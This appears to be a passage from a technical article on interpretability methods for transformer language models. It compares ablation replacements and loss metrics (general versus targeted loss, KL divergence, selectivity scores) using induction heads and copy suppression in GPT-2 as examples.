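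- optimal ablation, which writes $a^* = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x[L(x; c)]$, where $L(x; c)$ is the loss on $x$ when the head writes the constant $c$.

A toy head with a large average output shows how they differ. Suppose a model has to choose between two next tokens, B and C, and B is correct on a quarter of inputs. The head writes 16 when B is correct and 8 when C is. Later layers subtract 10 and use the result as the logit of B minus the logit of C, which is therefore +6 or −2. The head's average output, 10, carries no information about the next token, but the later layers rely on it because they always subtract it.

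| Replacement | Value written | Loss (nats) | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 or 8, as appropriate | 0.10 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Resample | 16 a quarter of the time, otherwise 8 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Counterfactual | 8 instead of 16, 16 instead of 8 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Optimal | 8.90 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Zeroing the head makes the logit difference −10 on every input. The model then gives C almost all the probability, and its loss is about 10 nats whenever the next token is B. Most of this damage comes from removing the constant part of the head's output. If the head wrote 10 on every input, it would carry no information, but zeroing it would still raise the loss by 1.81 nats, from 0.69 to 2.50. Replacing its output with its mean would change nothing. Those 1.81 nats are three quarters of the effect in the table.

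*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes a head's output as a mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study uses zero ablation to find out what happens when a group of heads stops working completely. Anyone who wants to prune heads needs to know the same thing, and zeroing requires no extra computation.

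Mean ablation measures how much the model gains from the *variation* in a head's output. It takes one extra pass over a dataset. Its weakness is that the mean can be a value the head never writes, like 10 in this example. Here the later layers only subtract, so a value of 10 leaves the model undecided, but a real MLP layer might respond to an intermediate value in a way it never did in training.

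Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on another input, so every replacement is a value the head produces. In 37.5% of cases, that input has the other answer, and the model then assigns a higher probability to the wrong token than to the right one. The effect is 2.5 times that of replacing the output with the mean, because it includes the harm done by false information. Resampling measures how much it matters that the head's output comes from this input rather than another. It requires a second run per input and adds sampling noise.

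Counterfactual ablation tests whether the head carries the one fact that differs between two prompts. In the table, the edited prompt has the opposite answer, so the head always writes the wrong value. If the edited prompt favoured neither token and the head wrote 10 on it, the effect would be only 0.60. Researchers also have to design edited prompts that match the originals almost token by token, which is feasible for templates but often not for ordinary prose.

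The gap between zero and mean ablation depends on how far average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated individual units with both methods and compared the resulting performance drops. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero. The choice of method therefore matters a lot in GPT-2, the model behind many of the results on induction heads.

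The choice of replacement matters much less in some other cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when zeros were used as the replacement and by 36.3% when means were used, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems.

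Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacements on general text. They ablated a random half of the entries in the vectors $r_i$, the weighted averages that heads compute before applying $W_O$. In Mistral 7B, this raised the loss from 1.89 nats to 2.49 with zeros, 2.43 with means and 2.35 with each entry's most common value. Resampling raised it to between 4.52 and 5.88, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing them from the same dataset.

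### Which text supplies the mean

Replacing a head's output with its mean over a dataset removes only the information that varies across that dataset. Suppose the toy head averages 10 on prompts for the task but 2 on general text. Replacing its output with 10 keeps the signal that the input is a task prompt, and the effect on task prompts is 0.60 nats. Using 2 instead removes that signal too, and the effect rises to 1.90 nats, even though the head, prompts and metric are the same.

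For induction, the choice of replacement depends on whether recognising that a text repeats counts as part of the behaviour. A mean over repeated random sequences keeps what the head writes on all such sequences, including any signal that the text repeats, and removes only what depends on the particular tokens. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), which studies language models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, takes the mean at each position over control prompts without repetition. This also removes any signal that the text repeats.

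Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, make the same point about the indirect-object task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the correct completion is "John". They recommend zero ablation when the study should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. Mean ablation suits the study of how the model picks the right name, taking as given that it will output one.

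Miller and colleagues also show that a model can have two correct circuits even when its algorithm is fully known. They used a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same in every input, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing destroys the information and makes the connection essential.

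If a researcher replaces a component's output with its mean over general text when measuring general loss, but with its mean over task prompts when measuring targeted loss, the two losses come from different ablated models. Part of the gap between them may then be due to the different replacements. Using the same constant in both tests avoids this. Zero ablation always uses zero, which is an advantage here despite the method's other problems.

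Means can also leak information about individual inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 prompts of differing length. At the last position of the longest prompt, this mean would include only that prompt and would equal the head's original output. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

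### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to know how well a model could do without the information in a component. They distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing it. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value, which may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

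They illustrate this with a classifier that has to distinguish two inputs and relies entirely on one component. If the component's information were missing, the sensible prediction would be 50% for each label, with a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both replacements delete the same information, but the second also spoofs the model by giving it false information about which input it received.

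Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by choosing the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input can have a lower expected loss. Let $g(c)$ be the average loss when the component writes $c$. A random replacement $A$ that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of $g(A)$, which cannot be lower than the minimum of $g$. For the toy head, resampling averages $g(16) = 4.50$ and $g(8) = 0.63$, while the minimum is 0.56, at $c = 8.90$. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the input.

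The constant has no general formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt. This method needs the most computation of the five and must be rerun whenever the set of ablated components changes, so they could not use it with search methods that test one connection after another.

In one comparison of the methods on the indirect-object task, each of the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small was ablated in turn. The average effect, measured as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with means and 0.0296 with counterfactual prompts, but only 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, the effect with optimal constants was 11% of the effect with zeros and 33% of the effect with means.

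The choice of replacement also changed the order of the components. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as their reference, since its replacements come from prompts that share most tokens with the original. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with this reference, against about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A list of the "most important heads" from zero ablation could therefore look quite different from one based on counterfactual ablation.

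These results are good evidence that spoofing accounts for much of what the usual methods measure. Still, an optimal effect is better read as a lower bound, the damage that no constant can avoid, than as the true importance, because the replacement can hold information about the task. The optimal constant for the toy head, for example, is 8.90 rather than 10 because C is the more common answer. The constant also depends on the text used to fit it, so fitting separate constants for general text and for induction again gives two different ablated models.

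A fitted constant can give a lower loss than the original head if loss is measured on the correct tokens. Replacing the 10 that the uninformative head always writes with 8.90 would lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.56, so the head's measured effect would be negative. Li and Janson rule this out by scoring against the intact model's own predictions, which no ablated model can match better than the intact model does.

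Researchers often object to zero ablation because it pushes activations off distribution, into combinations that the model never produced in training. Li and Janson consider this objection too broad. The values of other components usually determine a component's value almost fully, so nearly any replacement creates a new combination. A new combination does no harm if later layers respond to it in the same way, but even an ordinary value from another input can give them false information. Training with dropout, which randomly zeroes components, would teach later layers to treat zero as missing information. But it would produce a different model, probably one with more redundancy and so harder to analyze.

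### Replacing everything outside a circuit

The choice of replacement matters more when researchers keep a circuit and ablate the rest of the model. They call the circuit *faithful* if it can still perform the task alone. In the original measurement, which used mean ablation, the best-known circuit for the indirect-object task preserved 87% of the intact model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues found that this score was lower with resampling and higher when they ablated connections between components instead of whole components. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and the score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

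Their most striking case is a circuit for recalling athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B. A typical prompt asks for the sport of Phil Simms, who played American football, and the model must choose between football, baseball and basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing. With resampling, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit.

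A score of 0% is worse than chance, so the ablation did more than remove information. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, such as Babe Ruth, and so supplied evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit could not overcome this evidence, which is a harder task than recalling the sport without help. Miller and colleagues also note that the researchers who identified the circuit only wanted to locate where the model retrieves the fact, so the score does not refute them.

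*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which identifies the components behind individual predictions, finds the same sensitivity. Removing those components gives results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. But when those components are kept and everything else is replaced, the prediction survives in 33% of cases with zeros and only 3% with resampling. Zeroing everything else also deletes the components that lower the correct token's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The 33% survival rate is therefore weak evidence that the kept components form a complete circuit.

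*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One comparison set of heads kept 69.9% of the model's accuracy when zeros replaced the outputs of all other heads, yet zeroing that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. This may be because other heads did the same work, or because zeroing those other heads removed interference.

The replacement also affects which methods for finding important components look best. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several gradient-based methods do well when the test replaces activations with those from another input, but much less well when it replaces them with zeros. The paper's own method does well in both tests.

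### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Resampling can also test an explanation of what a head does. *Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research published in 2022, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. For instance, if a component only detects whether a number is even, its output on 4 should work just as well when the input is 10. Miller and colleagues consider it rigorous but often impractical, because it treats every path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

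An early application tested the two-head account of induction in a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers gave an induction head's queries, keys and values separate inputs. The real text supplied only the information relevant under that account: token embeddings for the queries and values, and what the previous-token head copied from the preceding position for the keys. Another text supplied everything else.

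The score used ordinary web text, but only positions where the current token was on a list of tokens after which induction is especially useful. At these positions, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' whole outputs with those from another text raised it to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 difference each restricted version recovered.

Restricting the values recovered 90%, restricting the keys 79%, and restricting the queries 51%. Restricting all three together recovered only 35%. A revised account, which let the queries and keys use the last three tokens and allowed for first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, recovered 86%.

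Spoofing could distort these percentages. The scrubbed parts contain information from another text, which can worsen the model's predictions even where the explanation is right, so 35% may understate how much the simple account explains. But the baseline of 0.213 also comes from resampling, and may overstate how much the induction heads contribute.

### Weight edits and a norm-matched control

Replacing a head's QK matrix $M$ with its symmetric part $M_S$ requires no replacement activation. The head computes its attention scores from $M_S$, then computes its output as usual. That output is still a weighted average of transformed vectors from the same text, so it is less artificial than a zero. The edited model is also the same on every text, so it is well suited to comparing general and targeted loss.

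The edit still sets the term $x_i^T M_A x_j$ to zero for every pair of positions. If $M_A$ draws more attention to some keys whatever the query is, the edit removes this constant preference along with the part that depends on the query, much as zeroing the toy head removes its constant output. A gentler edit would keep the preference by replacing the term with $\bar{x}^T M_A x_j$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average query vector.

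Setting individual weights to zero is also a choice of replacement value, though the choice sometimes makes little difference. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeros with average weights. Replacing weights with the average of the whole matrix instead of zero changed the typical damage, measured by KL divergence, by about 2%, while using column averages changed it by about 55%.

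A larger concern is that removing $M_A$ shrinks the matrix. For a head whose antisymmetric share is 0.707, the norm falls by 29%. Smaller scores make the softmax spread attention more evenly, so later layers may receive a blend of several tokens instead of the usual nearly clean copy of one. Any other change that weakened the scores might therefore cause some of the same damage.

One simple check is to scale $M_S$ up until it has the same norm as $M$. In the earlier two-by-two example, multiplying $M_S$ by $\sqrt{21/13} \approx 1.27$ raises the attention on the correct key from 73% to only 78%, compared with 95% in the intact head. Most of the loss in that example therefore comes from the missing directions rather than the smaller scale.

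A second check is to remove an equally large part of $M$ in random directions. Subtracting a random matrix $R$ with the same norm as $M_A$ would instead add noise, because $R$ would be nearly orthogonal to $M$ and the squared norm would increase to about $\lVert M \rVert_F^2 + \lVert R \rVert_F^2$.

A suitable control removes something that $M$ already contains. In GPT-2 small, $M$ responds to at most 64 independent directions at the query position. Let $P$ be the projection onto $k$ randomly chosen directions within that space. Then

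$$M = PM + (I-P)M, \qquad \lVert M \rVert_F^2 = \lVert PM \rVert_F^2 + \lVert (I-P)M \rVert_F^2.$$

On average, $PM$ holds a fraction $k/64$ of the squared norm, so matching a head with an antisymmetric share of 0.6 means removing about $64 \times 0.6^2 \approx 23$ directions. The researcher deletes $PM$, measures the loss, and repeats this with many random choices of $P$. Removing $M_A$ raises the induction loss of head 5.1 by 1.56 nats. If the random deletions typically raised it by about as much, that increase would be little evidence that antisymmetry in particular matters.

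Equal norms in the weights do not guarantee equal changes in attention scores, because real text may rarely produce some of the deleted directions. A stricter version would choose $k$ so that the average change in attention scores on the test text also matches.

Li reports no norm-matched control for replacing $M$ with $M_S$. The random control that Tiwari and colleagues ran on vision-language models comes close, but it matches the number of deleted modes, not their norm. Without a norm-matched control for head 5.1, we can conclude from the rise of 1.56 nats that induction depends on the part of $M$ that the edit removed, but we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to antisymmetry.

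## Scoring the damage: general loss and targeted loss

An ablation changes the model's loss on each token of a text, often only slightly. General and targeted loss average these changes over different sets of tokens, so the same ablation can look harmless by one measure and very damaging by the other.

### The dilution identity

Let $\delta_n$ be the change in loss on token $n$ of a text with $N$ tokens. Sort the tokens into types, such as "needs induction" and "everything else", with $N_k$ tokens of type $k$. Grouping the sum by type gives

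$$\Delta_{\text{general}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_n = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\left(\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n \in k}\delta_n\right) = \sum_k f_k\,\Delta_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the share of tokens that belong to type $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the mean effect on them. The identity holds exactly for any ablation, as long as every token belongs to exactly one type.

For example, removing the antisymmetric part of head 5.1's QK matrix raised the induction loss by 1.56 nats. Suppose that 1% of ordinary tokens need induction, that the edit costs 1.56 nats on each of them, and that nothing else changes. The general effect is then

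$$0.01 \times 1.56 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.0156 \text{ nats}.$$

Perplexity rises by only 1.6%, even though the model gives the correct token about a fifth of its former probability wherever predicting that token requires induction.

An effect of this size isn't hard to detect. On a test set of 128,000 tokens, its standard error would be about 0.0004 nats if the tokens were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because repeats cluster in particular documents. Ranking heads by general loss is harder, because a head whose ablation raises the loss by 0.03 nats on every token would rank above head 5.1 even if no single behaviour depended heavily on it.

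In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) applied the same arithmetic to the gap between two models. They compared a transformer with several models that combine information across positions in other ways, including H3, which uses convolutions (filters whose pattern does not depend on the text). They split the tokens of the Pile, a large text dataset for training language models, into "recall" tokens, which repeat something from earlier in the text, and all others.

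| Tokens | Share | Transformer loss | H3 loss | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6.4% | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 0.073 |
| Other | 93.6% | 2.52 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| All | 100% | 2.40 | 2.49 | 0.09 | 0.082 |

The two products add up to the overall gap, apart from rounding. Almost all of that 0.09-nat gap comes from one narrow weakness, although the overall figure alone could suggest a slight deficit in general quality.

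### How much ordinary text induction could help with

Arora and colleagues could not directly tell which tokens in raw text require recall, so they counted tokens that complete a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a passage that names Tim Rice twice. They excluded pairs that appeared more than 1,250 times in training, since a model can memorise common pairs such as "of the". The remaining 6.4% is a reasonable estimate of how often looking back is useful.

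*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 31.7%. Its billion-parameter model was trained without any loss on positions where copying what followed an earlier matching pair gives the correct token. This excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The definition includes common pairs, so it counts many tokens that a model could predict without looking back. The figure therefore measures how often induction would give the right answer, rather than how often a model needs it.

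With these shares, an effect of 1.56 nats on every such token would raise general loss by 0.10 or 0.49 nats. Both figures are far above 0.02 nats, the largest general effect Li found from removing the antisymmetric part of any one head. In natural text, the effect is therefore either weaker than on random tokens or affects a smaller share of tokens than assumed here.

There are at least three possible reasons. Li's runs on natural text used passages of only 128 tokens, which contain fewer repeats than longer ones. Natural text also offers other cues, so the model may depend less on head 5.1 there than on random sequences. Finally, the edit may improve some predictions, offsetting part of the damage. If recall tokens made up 6.4% of Li's text and the loss on other tokens stayed the same, the mean effect on recall tokens could be at most $0.02/0.064 \approx 0.31$ nats, a fifth of the effect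 on random tokens.

### Effects that cancel

The terms of the dilution identity can be negative. An induction head lowers the loss when an earlier pattern repeats and raises it when something else follows, as with "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 1.5 nats on the 2% of tokens where the pattern repeats, and lowers it by 0.5 nats on another 5% where the pattern misleads. The general effect is $0.030 - 0.025 = 0.005$ nats, so the head would look almost inactive even though it substantially changes 7% of predictions.

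Real heads help on some tokens and do harm on others. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open replica of the model's training data. The head did harm on almost as many tokens as it helped on. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 did harm on most tokens, though both helped on average.

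The same can happen with other scores. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), a preprint, reports a classification experiment in which removing six heads lost 257 correct positive answers but gained 50 correct negative ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.014. The separate counts suggest that these heads pushed the classifier towards positive answers, which a reader could not infer from the F1 score alone.

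### What each metric registers

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Other metrics use more or less of the model's prediction and can rank the same ablations differently. Suppose the next token is B and the model's only other options are C and D. The table shows three possible ablations.

| | Probability of B, C, D | Rise in cross-entropy | KL divergence | Change in logit of B minus logit of C | B still on top? |
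|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | – | – | – | yes |
| First ablation | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 0 | 0.17 | +1.39 | yes |
| Second ablation | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.98 | yes |
| Third ablation | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0 | no |

The KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the ablation, $p$, with the distribution after it, $p'$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p(v)\,\big[\ln p(v) - \ln p'(v)\big].$$

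The bracketed term is the rise in cross-entropy loss if $v$ is the next token. KL divergence is therefore the expected rise in loss when the next token is sampled from the intact model's predictions. It is never negative, so harm at one token position cannot cancel a benefit at another.

According to Li and Janson, KL divergence measures how important a component is for reproducing the model's original predictions, while cross-entropy on the true tokens measures how important it is for predicting well. By KL divergence, the first ablation in the table matters more than the second, but by cross-entropy it does not matter at all, because it changes the model's predictions without making them worse on this token.

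KL divergence also works when no correct answer exists. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), a preprint, averages it over the tokens of responses to open-ended prompts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses it to find circuits automatically, citing earlier tests in which it gave more consistent results than other metrics.

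McDougall and colleagues describe one weakness of KL divergence. If the correct token was already very unlikely, a component can change that token's probability by a large factor and barely change the KL divergence. When a probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats, but the corresponding term in the KL divergence is only 0.0023. KL divergence can therefore miss components that help predict surprising tokens.

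The logit difference suits tasks with two competing answers, such as the two names in the indirect-object task. It separates the choice between them from the model's general confidence, but it leaves out every other token. For example, the third ablation does not change the logit difference between B and C, even though the model now predicts D.

Top-1 accuracy measures how often the correct token is the model's first choice. It is easy to interpret but misses any change too small to alter that choice, so the correct token can lose most of its lead over other tokens without affecting accuracy. In the indirect-object task, some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues note that these heads do not lower it enough to change the top prediction, so accuracy would not detect their effect on prompts the model already gets right.

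### Selected positions in natural text

A researcher can compute cross-entropy at chosen positions in ordinary text instead of inventing a task. The recall tokens in *Zoology* are one set of such positions. *Just read twice* (2024) gives a fuller protocol for comparing models, and it also works for ablations.

1. Count how often each pair of tokens occurs in a sample of 10 million training documents.
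2. Run the model on 3,200 passages of 2,048 tokens each, and score only the last 1,024 tokens, so that each has plenty of context.
3. Separate the tokens that complete a repeated but rare pair from all the others, and report the loss on each group.

To isolate long-distance recall, one can also require the earlier occurrence to be at least 1,024 tokens back. An ablation's targeted and general effects come from the same runs on the same text, so the two scores differ only in which positions they include.

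However, the groups depend on a rule of thumb. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that models also recall looser matches, such as pairs with the same meaning, which an exact-match rule puts in the wrong group. The rule also counts as recall some rare pairs that a model could predict from grammar or topic. Both errors make the groups more alike, so the measured difference between them probably understates how much a component contributes specifically to recall.

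### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model uses context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. Before induction heads formed, the extra context lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards, it lowered the loss by about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters.

Large models can use context better than small ones and still have the same score. Most of their advantage over small models arises within the first ten tokens. This early gain lowers the loss at both the 50th token and the later token, so it cancels out in the difference between the two losses.

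Subtraction also explains why ablating most heads other than induction heads appears to *increase* in-context learning. If repetition can substitute for ordinary prediction, as Olsson and colleagues suggest, the dilution identity shows how the score could change.

Suppose ablating an ordinary head raises the loss by 0.3 nats on every token that the model cannot also predict from repetition, and does not change the loss on the rest. At position 50, little text has come before, so the model can predict only 5% of tokens from repetition, compared with 30% at position 500.

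| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 3.400 | 3.000 | −0.400 |
| Rise | 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 | 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.210 | −0.075 |
| After ablation | 3.685 | 3.210 | −0.475 |

The score indicates 19% more in-context learning, although the model has become worse at both positions. Reporting the two losses separately prevents this mistake.

The name of the score is also confusing, because "in-context learning" more often means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling it the *token-loss difference*. They compared it with accuracy on 19 tasks in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to infer each task from ten examples.

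They ablated induction heads and *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. The two groups overlap a little and their scores are correlated, so when ablating one group they spared the top 2% of heads in the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it much more. Ablating induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank in larger models.

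Much of the apparent disagreement about whether induction heads drive in-context learning comes from using "in-context learning" for two different measurements, the token-loss difference and performance on tasks. The token-loss difference averages over all kinds of web text, where exact repetition is common, while the tasks often require an answer that does not appear in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues also scored ablations token by token. They recorded how an ablation changed the loss on 10,000 tokens, one from each of 10,000 texts, and treated these changes as a vector. They then projected this vector onto the vector of changes in loss that occurred as induction heads formed. An ablation that undoes those changes gets a large score even if its increases and decreases in loss cancel in the mean.

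A large score is not enough to determine what a head does. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating one head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the whole change. Olsson and colleagues list this as unexplained.

### Means, medians, ratios and perplexity

The dilution identity works for means but not for medians. In the example where 1% of tokens need induction, the median effect is exactly zero. Real effects are also spread very unevenly across tokens. For head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues found that half of the head's total reduction in loss came from the 5% of tokens where it had the greatest effect.

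A mean includes rare effects, but a few extreme tokens can dominate it. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, a 10-nat rise in loss on one token raises the mean as much as a 0.01-nat rise on every token. A breakdown by percentile, as in *Copy Suppression*, distinguishes these cases. On the repeated-random-token task, predicting nearly every scored token requires induction, so the mean and median may be closer.

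Gaps in perplexity, unlike gaps in loss measured in nats, do not average to the overall gap. On recall tokens, H3 has a perplexity of 6.75 and the transformer has 2.16, a gap of 4.59. On other tokens, the perplexities are 12.60 and 12.45, a gap of 0.15. The average of these gaps, weighted by token frequency, is 0.43, but the overall perplexities, 12.06 and 11.01, differ by 1.05. Researchers should therefore add contributions in nats and convert the total to perplexity at the end.

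Perplexity ratios are safe because the perplexity after an ablation divided by the perplexity before it is $e^{\Delta}$, which depends only on the change in loss, $\Delta$. A rise of 0.02 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.02 whatever the starting value. The ratio of losses, however, also depends on the starting loss.

Some studies divide every effect by the largest one in the model. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) does this to compare a model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. It scores each component by how much ablating it lowers the logit difference, divided by the largest drop for any component, and sets negative values to zero. The top component in each model therefore scores 1, whether ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.1 or by 10. The scores show how evenly a model spreads a task over its components, but not whether one model depends on its top component more than the other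 does.

Setting negative values to zero also gives a score of zero to any component whose removal *improves* the logit difference. *Distilled Circuits* reports that such cases were rare in its experiments. In GPT-2 small, however, the heads that lower the correct name's logit would score zero, even though some of them have large effects.

### The case against random-token tests

Dilution and cancellation are the main arguments against relying on general loss. The usual alternative is to measure loss on repeated random tokens, but such sequences hardly ever occur in ordinary text, and repetition is the only cue they give the model. This induction loss therefore measures how much the model depends on a head when no other cue is available, which may have little to do with how much the head helps the model predict a news article or a conversation.

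A test on repeated random tokens also picks out heads known for other roles. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, includes such a test. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to the correct next token. But most of the circuit's name movers, which copy the right name to the output, also raised the correct token's logit, while its negative name movers lowered it. A head that ranks high on this test could therefore have any of several roles in natural text.

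Other heads may not show up in the standard test at all. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole multi-token words. To find the second kind, the researchers put the same multi-token word after both copies of a random sequence, then measured how much each head raised the probability of the word's *second* token before the model had read the first. A head with a large effect has information about more than the next token. The standard test cannot identify this ability because it has no multi-token words and scores only the next token.

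The random-token task is still a reasonable test of induction, because a large effect shows that the model's ability to use repetition depends on the ablated component. But it is hard to infer from that effect what the component mostly does.

### Copy suppression: explaining a head on all text

McDougall and colleagues tried to explain what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does across the model's whole training distribution. They found that it mainly performs *copy suppression*. In the phrase "All's fair in love and war", earlier layers predict "love" after "and" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

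McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head's useful effect was greatest, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. The head's weights also provided evidence of copy suppression. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most.

They then tested how much of the head's effect this account covers. They kept only two features of the head: attention to tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token. Mean values replaced everything else. With $D_{\text{kept}}$ as the average KL divergence from the intact model after this edit, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ as the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its mean, the share explained is

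$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This percentage depends on the metric. The account explains 82% when scored by the net change in loss, but only 45% when scored by the average *absolute* change in loss. Small gains and losses cancel in the net score but not in the absolute score. McDougall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to many tokens on which the head is not very useful. Parts of the same edit also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so 76.9% is less distinctive than it first appears.

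Even so, the study is good evidence that researchers can explain what a head does on general text, not only on a narrow task. It also shows how a targeted score can mislead. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 works against the correct answer more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. The head would seem harmful if judged by induction loss alone, but on ordinary text its suppression of copying reduces the average loss.

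The random-token test did point to the right mechanism, however. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that suppress copying on random sequences also tend to suppress the correct name in the indirect-object task, and concluded that both are cases of one general behaviour. General text was still necessary to find out whether this behaviour is useful.

### Measuring selectivity

A high targeted effect may simply reflect broad damage. Disabling an early layer, for instance, might ruin induction along with everything else. To measure whether an ablation harms the target *in particular*, one can subtract the general effect:

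$$S = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{general}}.$$

If the target tokens are a share $f$ of the same text, the dilution identity gives $\Delta_{\text{general}} = f\Delta_{\text{target}} + (1-f)\Delta_{\text{other}}$, and therefore

$$S = (1-f)\,(\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}).$$

For a rare behaviour, subtracting the general effect is almost the same as subtracting the effect on other tokens. But if the target makes up 31.7% of the text, subtracting the general effect shrinks the difference by almost a third, so it is better to subtract $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ directly.

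Dividing the targeted effect by the general effect gives a convenient unitless score, but the score becomes unreliable when the general effect is near zero. In the table, the targeted effect stays at 1.56 nats and only the general effect varies.

| General effect (nats) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1.540 | 78 |
| 0.002 | 1.558 | 780 |
| 0 | 1.560 | undefined |
| −0.002 | 1.562 | −780 |

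The difference barely changes, while the ratio rises tenfold, becomes undefined and then changes sign. Sampling error of a few thousandths of a nat could move a head from one row to another. The ratio is least reliable for the highly selective components researchers most want to use it on, because their general effect is near zero almost by definition.

A bounded alternative is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{general}}}{|\Delta_{\text{target}}| + |\Delta_{\text{general}}|},$$

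which always lies between −1 and 1. With effects of 1.56 and 0.02 nats it equals 0.975. But a head with effects of 0.003 and 0.00001 nats would score 0.993 and rank higher, although removing it does almost nothing. This measure needs a minimum targeted effect, which the researcher should set before looking at the results.

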